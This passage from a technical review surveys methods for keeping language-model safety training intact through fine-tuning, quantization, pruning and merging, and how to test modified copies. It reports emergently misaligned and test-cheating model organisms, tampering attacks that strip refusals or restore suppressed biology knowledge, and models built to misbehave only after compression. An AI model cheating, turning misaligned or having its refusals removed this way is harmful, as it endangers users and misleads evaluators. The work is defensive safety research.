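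The second organism misbehaves without such a trigger. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then misbehaved on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When a user complained of boredom, for example, the model suggested expired medications. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions as misaligned.

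To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. They couldn't target the second behaviour in this way because it has no trigger, so they used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. They compared four main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the good answers.
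- Prefix training cuts off a bad answer at a random point and trains the model to continue with a correction. It adapts a remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, is GRPO with unfinished bad answers added as extra starting points.

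### How PEARL works

Once a model usually starts its answers well, ordinary reinforcement learning rarely shows it a bad start, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. PEARL supplies the bad starts:

1. The misbehaving model answers each training prompt 50 times, and the researchers keep the answers that show the unwanted behaviour.
2. The model can first go through a short round of supervised fine-tuning, though this step is optional.
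3. For each prompt, the model writes four answers from scratch. It also writes four continuations from each of two unfinished bad answers, cut off at random points within the first 256 tokens.
4. A rule or a judge model scores only the newly written text. In the cheating experiment, the right answer earns +1 and the hinted wrong answer earns −1.
5. Each score r becomes (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the average and σ the spread of the scores from the same starting point. Training makes text with a positive result more likely and text with a negative result less likely.

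If one of four continuations recovers and gives the right answer while the other three cheat, μ is −0.5 and σ is about 0.87. The recovery then gets +1.7 and each cheating answer gets −0.6. If all four continuations are right, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Plain GRPO has this problem once nearly all the answers are good.

The same problem can arise when nearly all the answers are bad. On the small Qwen3-4B, GRPO without a supervised start left the cheating rate at 74.8%, and the model answered only 25.1% of ordinary questions correctly.

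### Does the cheating come back?

He and colleagues tried two kinds of further training, one on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints and the other on examples of the cheating itself. The table gives the cheating rate of GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs.

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
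| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix training | 8.4% | – | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

The unrelated reasoning data roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods tested, including PEARL. PEARL ended up lower mainly because it started lower. The test had 200 questions and counted only those the model answered correctly without a hint, so the rise from 2.0% to 4.1% is only about two extra answers per run.

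GPT-OSS-20B cheated on 26.1% of questions before anyone taught it to cheat. After training on the reasoning data, all three models still cheated less often than that. Models trained with every method except PEARL exceeded that rate only after training on 2,000 examples of cheating.

Prefix training did no better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, although it used the same kind of unfinished bad answers as PEARL. Practice at recovering therefore seems to help more when the model has to produce its own correction than when it copies a prepared one.

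On Qwen3-4B, the effect of plain supervised fine-tuning lasted better than that of PEARL. After training on 500 cheating examples, both models cheated about 7.5% of the time, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less. He et al. suggest that supervised fine-tuning works well here because its examples target the exact trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same examples gave it no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B. After training on the unrelated reasoning data, the two Qwen3-4B models cheated at similar rates, 4.5% and 4.0%.

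### Does the broad misalignment come back?

Training on the reasoning data did not bring back the emergent misalignment. The supervised model's misalignment rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and PEARL's stayed at about 0.1%. Further training on insecure code did bring it back, but by very different amounts. In this comparison, GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
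|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS-20B | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Prefix training | 1.56% | 5.12% | 8.86% | 12.54% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

The original model, in the first row, is a control because it had never learned the behaviour. It became misaligned faster than any of the repaired models. If the repairs had only hidden the misalignment, the repaired models should have relearned it faster than the original. The repair training seems instead to have made them harder to misalign. Giving the original model the same safety training before training it on the insecure code would show whether the repaired models kept any trace of the old behaviour.

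PEARL's lead over GRPO is partly due to using up to three times as many answers per prompt in training. When both methods used 24, PEARL still had a lower misalignment rate after 18,000 examples, at 0.12% compared with 1.50% for GRPO. The same judge model scored PEARL's answers in training and in the test, but three other judges gave similar results, with PEARL at or below 1.4% throughout.

PEARL needs samples of the bad behaviour and a judge that can recognise it, so it can't fix behaviour that nobody has noticed. He and colleagues tested it only against further training, so it is unknown whether its effects would survive quantization, pruning or merging.

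### Blocking the internal features behind a behaviour

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give wrong financial advice, which made 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many thousands of simpler features, to find 20 features linked to misalignment. Changing these features in the original model caused misalignment, and making the opposite change in the misaligned copy reduced it.

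Next, they fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For features that grow stronger with misalignment, the penalty is

λ Σ max(0, zₖ − z⁰ₖ)²,

where zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model being trained, z⁰ₖ is its strength in the original, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model pays nothing unless a feature grows beyond its original strength. For features that weaken with misalignment, the penalty works in the opposite direction.

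After one pass through the data, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models still learned to give the bad advice almost as well as before. The 20 features came from the financial data but worked for the other subjects too.

With more passes the misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty that stayed in place throughout. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the cause in three ways:

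- They froze all the layers after the penalised one. The misalignment still returned, so it did not depend on changes in those later layers.
- They replaced the internal states at the penalised layer with those of the original model as it wrote each answer. This removed the misalignment, so its cause lay at that layer or earlier.
- They searched the penalised layer again and found new features that controlled misalignment. Blocking these as well kept the rate lower.

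Training had apparently bypassed the first 20 features. This was a severe test, because every extra pass trained the model further on bad advice. It does not show what would happen if a developer removed the penalty and then trained the model on harmless data.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko worked on a different weakness, which is that refusal depends on a small set of neurons. They compared a model's activity on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and selected the neurons that differed most. Then they deleted the most important of these neurons, trained the model to prefer safe answers, deleted the next group, and continued until all the selected neurons were gone. Finally, they put the deleted neurons back. By then the model had learned to refuse using other neurons, so the finished model had both sets.

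To test the result, they searched the finished model for safety neurons again and deleted the ones they found. They also tried erasing the refusal direction. A judge model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). Each table cell gives the score without the training and then with it.

| Model | Safety neurons deleted | Refusal direction erased |
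|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Much of the improvement came from temporarily deleting the right neurons. For Gemma-2-2B, the same training with no deletions left the first score at 0.52, and deleting random neurons left it at 0.50.

General ability fell only slightly, with no score on five standard tests dropping by more than four points. Over-refusal was at most 4%, but that figure may be too low because the training data included 150 prompts from the same collection as the over-refusal test.

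These tests used deliberate attacks on the safety mechanism. Ordinary pruning doesn't target safety neurons, so refusals that survive a targeted attack would probably survive ordinary pruning too, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not check this. They also did not test attacks by fine-tuning. Having more neurons that produce refusals may not help much if further training changes all of them together.

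### Training against rounding errors

Training a model under simulated rounding can make its forgetting survive quantization, but in Khan and Sohel's experiments it also destroyed most of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tried a milder approach for refusals. After ordinary safety training, they added a short stage of zeroth-order optimisation, which tests slightly disturbed copies of the model to find out which way to move the weights. If f is the model's error on safety examples, θ is its weights, v is a random direction and β is a small distance, the estimate is

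g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v,

and the weights take a small step in the direction opposite to g.

Over many steps, zeroth-order training lowers the average error near the weights, rather than the error at the weights themselves. Suppose one setting of the weights has an error of 0.1 that jumps to 0.9 after a small disturbance, while another has an error of 0.2 that hardly changes. Ordinary training moves towards the first setting, but zeroth-order training moves towards the second, which should survive rounding better.

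The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each stage. The last column gives results with the activations rounded as well as the weights, which is a much harsher change than rounding the weights alone.

| Stage | Unquantized | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After 100 steps of ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
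| After the zeroth-order stage | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The extra stage helped most when the activations were rounded too, where the figure from a second judge model fell from 25.0% to 17.7%. It added only 13% to the training time. Ten steps of the extra stage also gave lower attack success rates on disturbed models than ten more steps of ordinary training.

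For the results in the table, the extra stage changed only the layers most sensitive to disturbance. Liu and colleagues recommend this, but their figures are mixed. Applying the stage without selecting layers gave an ASR of 6.7% with 4-bit weights, better than the 9.0% in the table, but 14.0% when the activations were rounded too.

Liu and colleagues tested quantization and random noise in the weights or activations. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a consistent direction, often much further than quantization does, so these results are weak evidence about whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning.

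### Repairing refusals during quantization

A developer can also let fine-tuning weaken refusals and repair them afterwards. Healing after pruning makes this kind of repair with another training run, while the continual-learning remedies change the fine-tuning itself. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, built the repair into quantization, a step many developers carry out anyway.

They first trained a probe on each layer of the original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After fine-tuning, they chose the scaling and clipping of the quantized weights to meet two goals. For harmless requests, each layer's output should stay the same. For harmful requests, the internal state h should move to the harmful side of the probe's boundary, which they encouraged by minimising

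log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w and b define the boundary. The loss is 0.69 for a state on the boundary and 0.05 for one with w·h + b equal to 3, so it pushes hardest on harmful requests that the model treats as harmless.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, sometimes with harmful examples mixed in, and rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits. The table compares the share of harmful answers with and without the repair. It also includes Lyu and colleagues' method of leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it at deployment.

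| Harmful share of training data | No repair | Safety prompt added at deployment | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 51.0% | 19.6% | 11.0% |

The repair lowered general-knowledge scores by less than one point in these three cases. It took 1.4 hours of computing on one type of graphics card, compared with 14.5 for the fine-tuning. But with harmless data there was little to repair, and the safety prompt did almost as well. The repair was more useful when harmful examples had slipped into the data.

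The repair also worked less well with fewer bits. For a model trained on 10% harmful data, the repaired copy gave harmful answers to 8.7% of requests with 8-bit weights and activations, and to 13.6% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Rounding both to 4 bits cut the rate to 2.9%, but only because the model could no longer write coherent answers.

Tan and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so the repaired copies may also refuse more harmless requests. They also did not test whether the restored refusals would survive another round of fine-tuning.

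### Building safety into pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* shows that safer pretraining can help safety training last through later fine-tuning. It compares models of 1.7 billion parameters that all had the same kind of safety training after pretraining and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics. The attack success rate of the standard model nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, while that of the model with safer pretraining rose only slightly. The paper describes all the starting rates as near zero, but these figures imply that the standard model started at about 10%.

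In the pretraining data, the researchers rewrote moderately harmful web pages to explain the dangers and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also added educational texts about why such requests are harmful and inserted a special tag throughout unsafe passages. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another, measured after the mathematics training.

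| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added | about 8% |

Removing the unsafe text without replacing it made the model less safe, perhaps because the model had no examples of how to respond to harmful material. The timing of the tags also mattered, and the attack success rate was about 30% when the researchers added them only after pretraining.

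This approach requires pretraining a new model, along with about 100 billion tokens of specially written text. The durability test covers only one small, harmless dataset and one model size. It doesn't include everyday instructions such as Alpaca's, which weakened refusals much more reliably than mathematics did in Cao and colleagues' tests.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering worked much better for O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted their models to lack specific knowledge about biological threats. A model can't reveal facts it never learned, but it may need examples of harmful requests to learn to refuse them. This would explain why filtering removed knowledge in one study and weakened refusals in the other.

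The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version deleted all of them. Another version used a small classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

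Earlier protections added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, while the models pretrained on filtered data resisted 10,000. The main weakness of these models is that they can still use dangerous facts supplied in a prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of protections withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the facts in the prompt.

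O'Brien and colleagues tested fine-tuning. Rounding or pruning the model's weights should not restore the missing knowledge either, but merging the model with one that has that knowledge probably would.

### Distilling a model after unlearning

Once a model has the dangerous knowledge, its developer can't filter it out. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the developer first uses an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model has the same design but starts from random weights, and it learns by matching the unlearned model's predictions on unlabelled pretraining text.

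The new model copies only the predictions, so it should not pick up knowledge that the unlearning left hidden in the old weights.

The researchers tried this with three unlearning methods, including GradDiff and RMU. In each case, the new model relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than the model that had only gone through unlearning, though the benefit was smaller for RMU when the ability was arithmetic. The result seems to depend on how well unlearning suppresses the unwanted ability while preserving the others, because the new model also copies the unlearned model's mistakes.

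Distillation avoids the work of labelling all the pretraining data, but the developer still has to train a new model. These experiments tested it only against attempts to retrain the lost ability. If the knowledge is missing from the new weights, rounding or pruning them should not bring it back either, and checking this would take far less compute than the distillation.

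## How should a modified model be tested?

The best way to test a modified model is to compare it with the original on the same prompts, in the software that people will use. A few hundred prompts can reveal a change of five or six percentage points in how often the model refuses, but not a change of one or two. The original model's developer can also modify it before release and measure which suppressed behaviour returns.

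### Test the copy that people will use

A test should cover the exact model file, prompt template, software and settings that users get, because any of these can change the result. Perplexity evaluated R1 1776 at full precision but served a quantized copy, so its tests missed the censorship that its customers saw. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, adding a few words to the prompt template sharply raised the attack success rate.

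Some differences between test runs are easy to miss. Llama-3.2's chat template includes a date, so Kaya used the same date in every run to keep the prompts identical. Kaya also ran some models in two programs, and sent both the same token IDs so that neither could format the prompts in its own way. The unquantized models behaved about the same in both, with gaps of 2.5 and 0.8 points that chance could explain. Anyone whose copies need different software should run the original model in each program. Doing so would have settled the main doubt about Kadadekar's audit.

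Test results can also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama versions fulfil more unsafe requests on average, but had no clear effect on the Mistral versions. The researchers recommend testing every setting that users can change, including extreme values.

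### Give the original the same prompts

Suppose a tester gives 400 harmful requests to the original and the copy, and the judge's label differs on 16% of them, or 64 prompts. A Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed about as many labels in Kaya's tests (15.8%) without any clear shift in the overall rate. If b prompts flip from refusal to compliance and c flip the other way, the ASR shifts by (b − c)/n, where n is the number of prompts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

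√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ √(d/n),

where d is the share of prompts whose labels differ. Here √(0.16/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when a shift is about twice its standard error, so a shift under about 4 points can't be told from none. If 40 prompts flipped towards compliance and 24 towards refusal, the shift would be exactly 4 points, which is a borderline result.

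Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The table gives the smallest measured shift that would stand out from chance.

| Prompts | 16% of labels differ | 8% of labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 800 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,600 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

A test would still miss a true shift of exactly this size about half the time. A tester needs about 800 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 4 points when 16% of labels differ.

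Kaya ran into this limit when comparing the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with a model that had the same rounding errors but stored its weights in 16 bits. The two should behave almost identically, but on the first 150 prompts, harmful replies rose by 0.7 points in one and 4.7 in the other. That 4-point gap was within the margin of error of about 5 points. On all 562 prompts, the rises were 4.8 and 6.2 points.

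Testing both models on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If each model complied with 40% of requests, giving them different sets of 400 prompts would raise the standard error of the difference from 2 percentage points to 3.5. Bringing it back down to 2 would take 1,200 prompts per model.

A test that finds no shift does not prove that there is none. Kaya treated a copy as equivalent to its original only if the whole 90% margin of error around the measured shift lay within 5 points of zero. To pass with 400 prompts and 16% of labels differing, a copy would need a measured shift below about 1.7 points. A tester who checks 20 languages or settings at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm, and should correct for the number of tests.

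### Include a change known to be harmless

An 8-bit copy is a good control when testing a 4-bit copy, because rounding to 8 bits barely changes the overall refusal rate. If the 8-bit copy's refusal rate shifts as much as the 4-bit copy's, the tester should suspect the software or the prompts before the rounding.

A harmless version of fine-tuning is harder to arrange. In the Canadian study, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the original answers with the model's own. The training process was the same, but the model learned little new. It was only slightly less safe than before training, and much safer than when trained on the original answers. A developer could use the same control to check whether the data or the training process is weakening refusals.

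### Ask harmless questions as well as harmful ones

Testing a modified model on harmless requests shows whether it has become more compliant in general, as the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B may have. Its refusal rate on plainly safe requests was 6.4 percentage points lower than the original model's, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The choice of harmful prompts can change whether a modified model appears safer or less safe than the original. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and tested it on 1,840 questions from four collections. The fine-tuned model was clearly safer than the original on one collection and less safe on another. Testers should therefore use more than one collection and report the results for each separately.

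In the same experiments, safety generally got worse during the first or second pass through the fine-tuning data and improved in later passes. Testing a model after one pass could therefore overstate the damage in the final version that users get.

### Check the labels against people

Judge models can miss harmful replies. In Kaya's main test of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, while humans labelled 38.3% harmful. The judge and the human labels differed on 27.9% of replies cut off by the length limit and on 12.9% of the rest, so allowing longer replies is an easy improvement.

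Judges can also label nonsense as harmful. When the Canadian researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, the model started answering harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of those letters as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B after the same training. Much of these increases was probably not real. The researchers recommend always measuring how coherent the replies are, and suggest rewriting the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions if a model will only answer in that format.

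If a judge makes the same mistakes on the original and modified models, they distort the comparison less because some of the errors cancel out. But modifying a model can change the length or style of its replies, and the judge may then make different mistakes on each model.

Human readers can label only some of the replies. Kaya read every pair of replies where the judge had labelled only one harmful, plus random samples of 25 pairs where it had labelled both harmful and 25 where it had labelled neither harmful. Weighting the results from each group by the group's size gives an estimate for the whole test. Kaya hid which model had written each reply, but was the only reader. A second reader would show how often people disagree.

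### Repeat fine-tuning runs

Two models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings can differ in how many unsafe requests they fulfil. The first Canadian study tested 150 fine-tuned versions on 440 unsafe requests, using five random seeds to vary details of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

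The same model also gave different answers when tested several times at a temperature of 0.7, and the answers generally varied more after fine-tuning. Given the same request for racist abuse, one fine-tuned Llama produced a reprimand in one run and the abuse in another. A single test could therefore, by chance, make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

How much testing is needed depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that ships one fine-tuned copy needs to test that copy, and to repeat the tests several times if the model chooses words at random. Someone who claims that a dataset or a repair method is safe also needs to test models from several training runs, because retraining on the same data produces a new model, and the old model's results may not apply to it.

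A provider's monitoring can interfere with tests of a hosted model. While researchers were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign text, and they had to drop ten of the 440 prompts.

### A cheap first screen

Someone who makes dozens of copies may not be able to run every test on each one. Kadadekar built a quick screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index, to decide which copies to test fully first. It is based on the audit's finding that copies that had lost refusals also tended to word the remaining ones less consistently. An original might open almost every refusal with the same phrase, while a damaged copy uses many different openings and takes longer to finish.

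The index compares each copy with its original on four features:

- how often replies use the most common opening
- how many different openings appear
- how evenly the replies are spread across those openings
- how long the average refusal is

Each change is rescaled so that the smallest in the set of copies counts as 0 and the largest as 1. The index is then

RTSI = Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where φᵢ is the rescaled change in feature i. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals.

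Kadadekar treated scores below 0.10 as low risk, which cleared 23 of the 45 modified copies and sent the other 22 for full testing. Those 22 included all ten copies that had lost many refusals without a large drop in text quality. With only ten such copies, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%.

The index needs recalibrating for new models or software because its scale, weights and cut-off all come from those 45 copies. Suppose the drop in frequency of the most common opening ranges from zero to 50 percentage points across the set. A copy with a drop of 20 points then scores 0.4 on that feature. Adding a badly damaged copy with a drop of 100 points would lower that score to 0.2, even though the first copy had not changed.

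Kadadekar refitted the scale and weights with one copy left out at a time, and the screen still caught all ten. This check did not test the choice of features or the cut-off. Recalibration requires full safety tests on a sample of the new copies, so the index saves work only when many more copies need checking.

A simpler measure, the number of different openings, did almost as well, catching nine of the ten copies by itself. The change in refusal rate caught only eight, which is odd because Kadadekar defined the dangerous copies by their fall in refusals. The two figures may come from different ways of scoring. A low score does not prove that a copy is safe, and Kadadekar recommends testing quality and safety in parallel so that copies that write well are still tested for safety.

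### Add attacks, long contexts and other languages

Testing only with direct requests in English can miss failures that appear only under adaptive attack, in another language, or when a harmful request is scattered through a long document. Tests for these failures also need to compare the modified model with the original, because the original may already have had the same weaknesses.

Tests of long contexts should also include the short version of each request for comparison. When requests are translated into other languages, fluent speakers should check a sample of the translations.

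Each condition needs enough prompts to give a reasonably precise result. Splitting 400 prompts between eight languages leaves 50 in each, and if 16% of labels differ, the standard error in one language is nearly 6 points. Testing fewer languages with more prompts in each is better, starting with the training language and the ones most users speak.

### Test again after every change

A developer might fine-tune a model, merge it with another and then quantize the result. Passing a test after the first step is weak evidence of how the final copy will behave. The developer should compare each new version with the first safety-tuned model as well as with the version before it. If four changes each lower the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, every version could pass a 400-prompt comparison with the one before it, even though the total drop is 12 points.

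A model can also be built to pass safety tests and misbehave only after compression or merging, so testing the downloaded version is not enough.

### What the first developer can do

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't control what people do to it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that the risk assessment for such a release should include the ways someone could feasibly modify the model. Researchers call tests that make such modifications tampering attacks, although some of the changes are ordinary.

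Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks that tamper with the model to attacks that only change the prompt. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, including Wanda pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. The table shows how accurately the original model and the models produced by four of the methods answered a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing scores 25%. The last column gives each model's conversation score out of 10 before any attack.

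| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Testing with prompt attacks alone would have suggested that circuit breaking had removed nearly all the knowledge, but fine-tuning on at most 128 examples brought most of it back within 16 steps. Some of those examples were biology papers, so the models could have learned a little, but probably not enough to explain such a large recovery. The model trained with TAR resisted tampering much better but could barely hold a conversation.

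Tampering tests may be useful even for models whose weights stay private. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and matched or beat secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning could therefore give developers a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. All of these models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though, and others may behave differently.

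Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a toolkit that lets a developer run such tests with a single script. They applied nine attacks to 21 open models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its abilities may comply without being much help. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Every model, including five with extra defences against tampering, scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it.

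The 0.74 is a worst case and mostly reflects sabotage, so it doesn't predict what happens when someone fine-tunes a model on recipes. The toolkit also includes fine-tuning on harmless data, and a developer should report those results separately. I would add tests of the most popular quantized formats, light pruning and a merge with a common specialist model, to cover other changes that could undo safety fine-tuning by accident.

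OpenAI simulated a more determined attacker before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed the attacker had expert knowledge and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. They then trained the model further on biology, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges.

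On one set of long-form biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' score. A refusal test would not have measured that ability. The extra training also taught the model new skills, so the result shows what an attacker could achieve, not only what safety training had suppressed.

The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They did not retrain the other open models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already do with them. The conclusion applies only to gpt-oss, and a stronger model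 could fail the same test.

### Who has to test?

Under the European Union's AI Act, people who modify a model rarely take on the duties of the company that made it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Almost none of the changes in the preceding sections would use close to a third of the original model's training compute. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. A third of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens is about 2 trillion, while fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of 200 tokens each uses one million. Rounding, pruning and merging need little or no training.

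The threshold is only a rule of thumb. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the main question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very powerful model could arguably change its systemic risk, even if it takes almost no compute. That would have to be decided case by case.

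Becoming a provider would not necessarily require a safety test either. The FAQ limits such a provider's duties to the modification, mainly documenting the changes and the new training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also evaluate their models and test them adversarially. The FAQ does not specify whether this must cover quantized or fine-tuned copies.

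The original provider can't avoid its duties by changing its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, notes that the one-third threshold applies only to other companies. Any later fine-tuning by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle.

The one-third rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers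 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Commission plans to update the guidelines as technology changes, so a company should check the current version before relying on the threshold. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, not liability law, so a company whose modified chatbot causes harm could face claims even if it had no duty to test under the Act.
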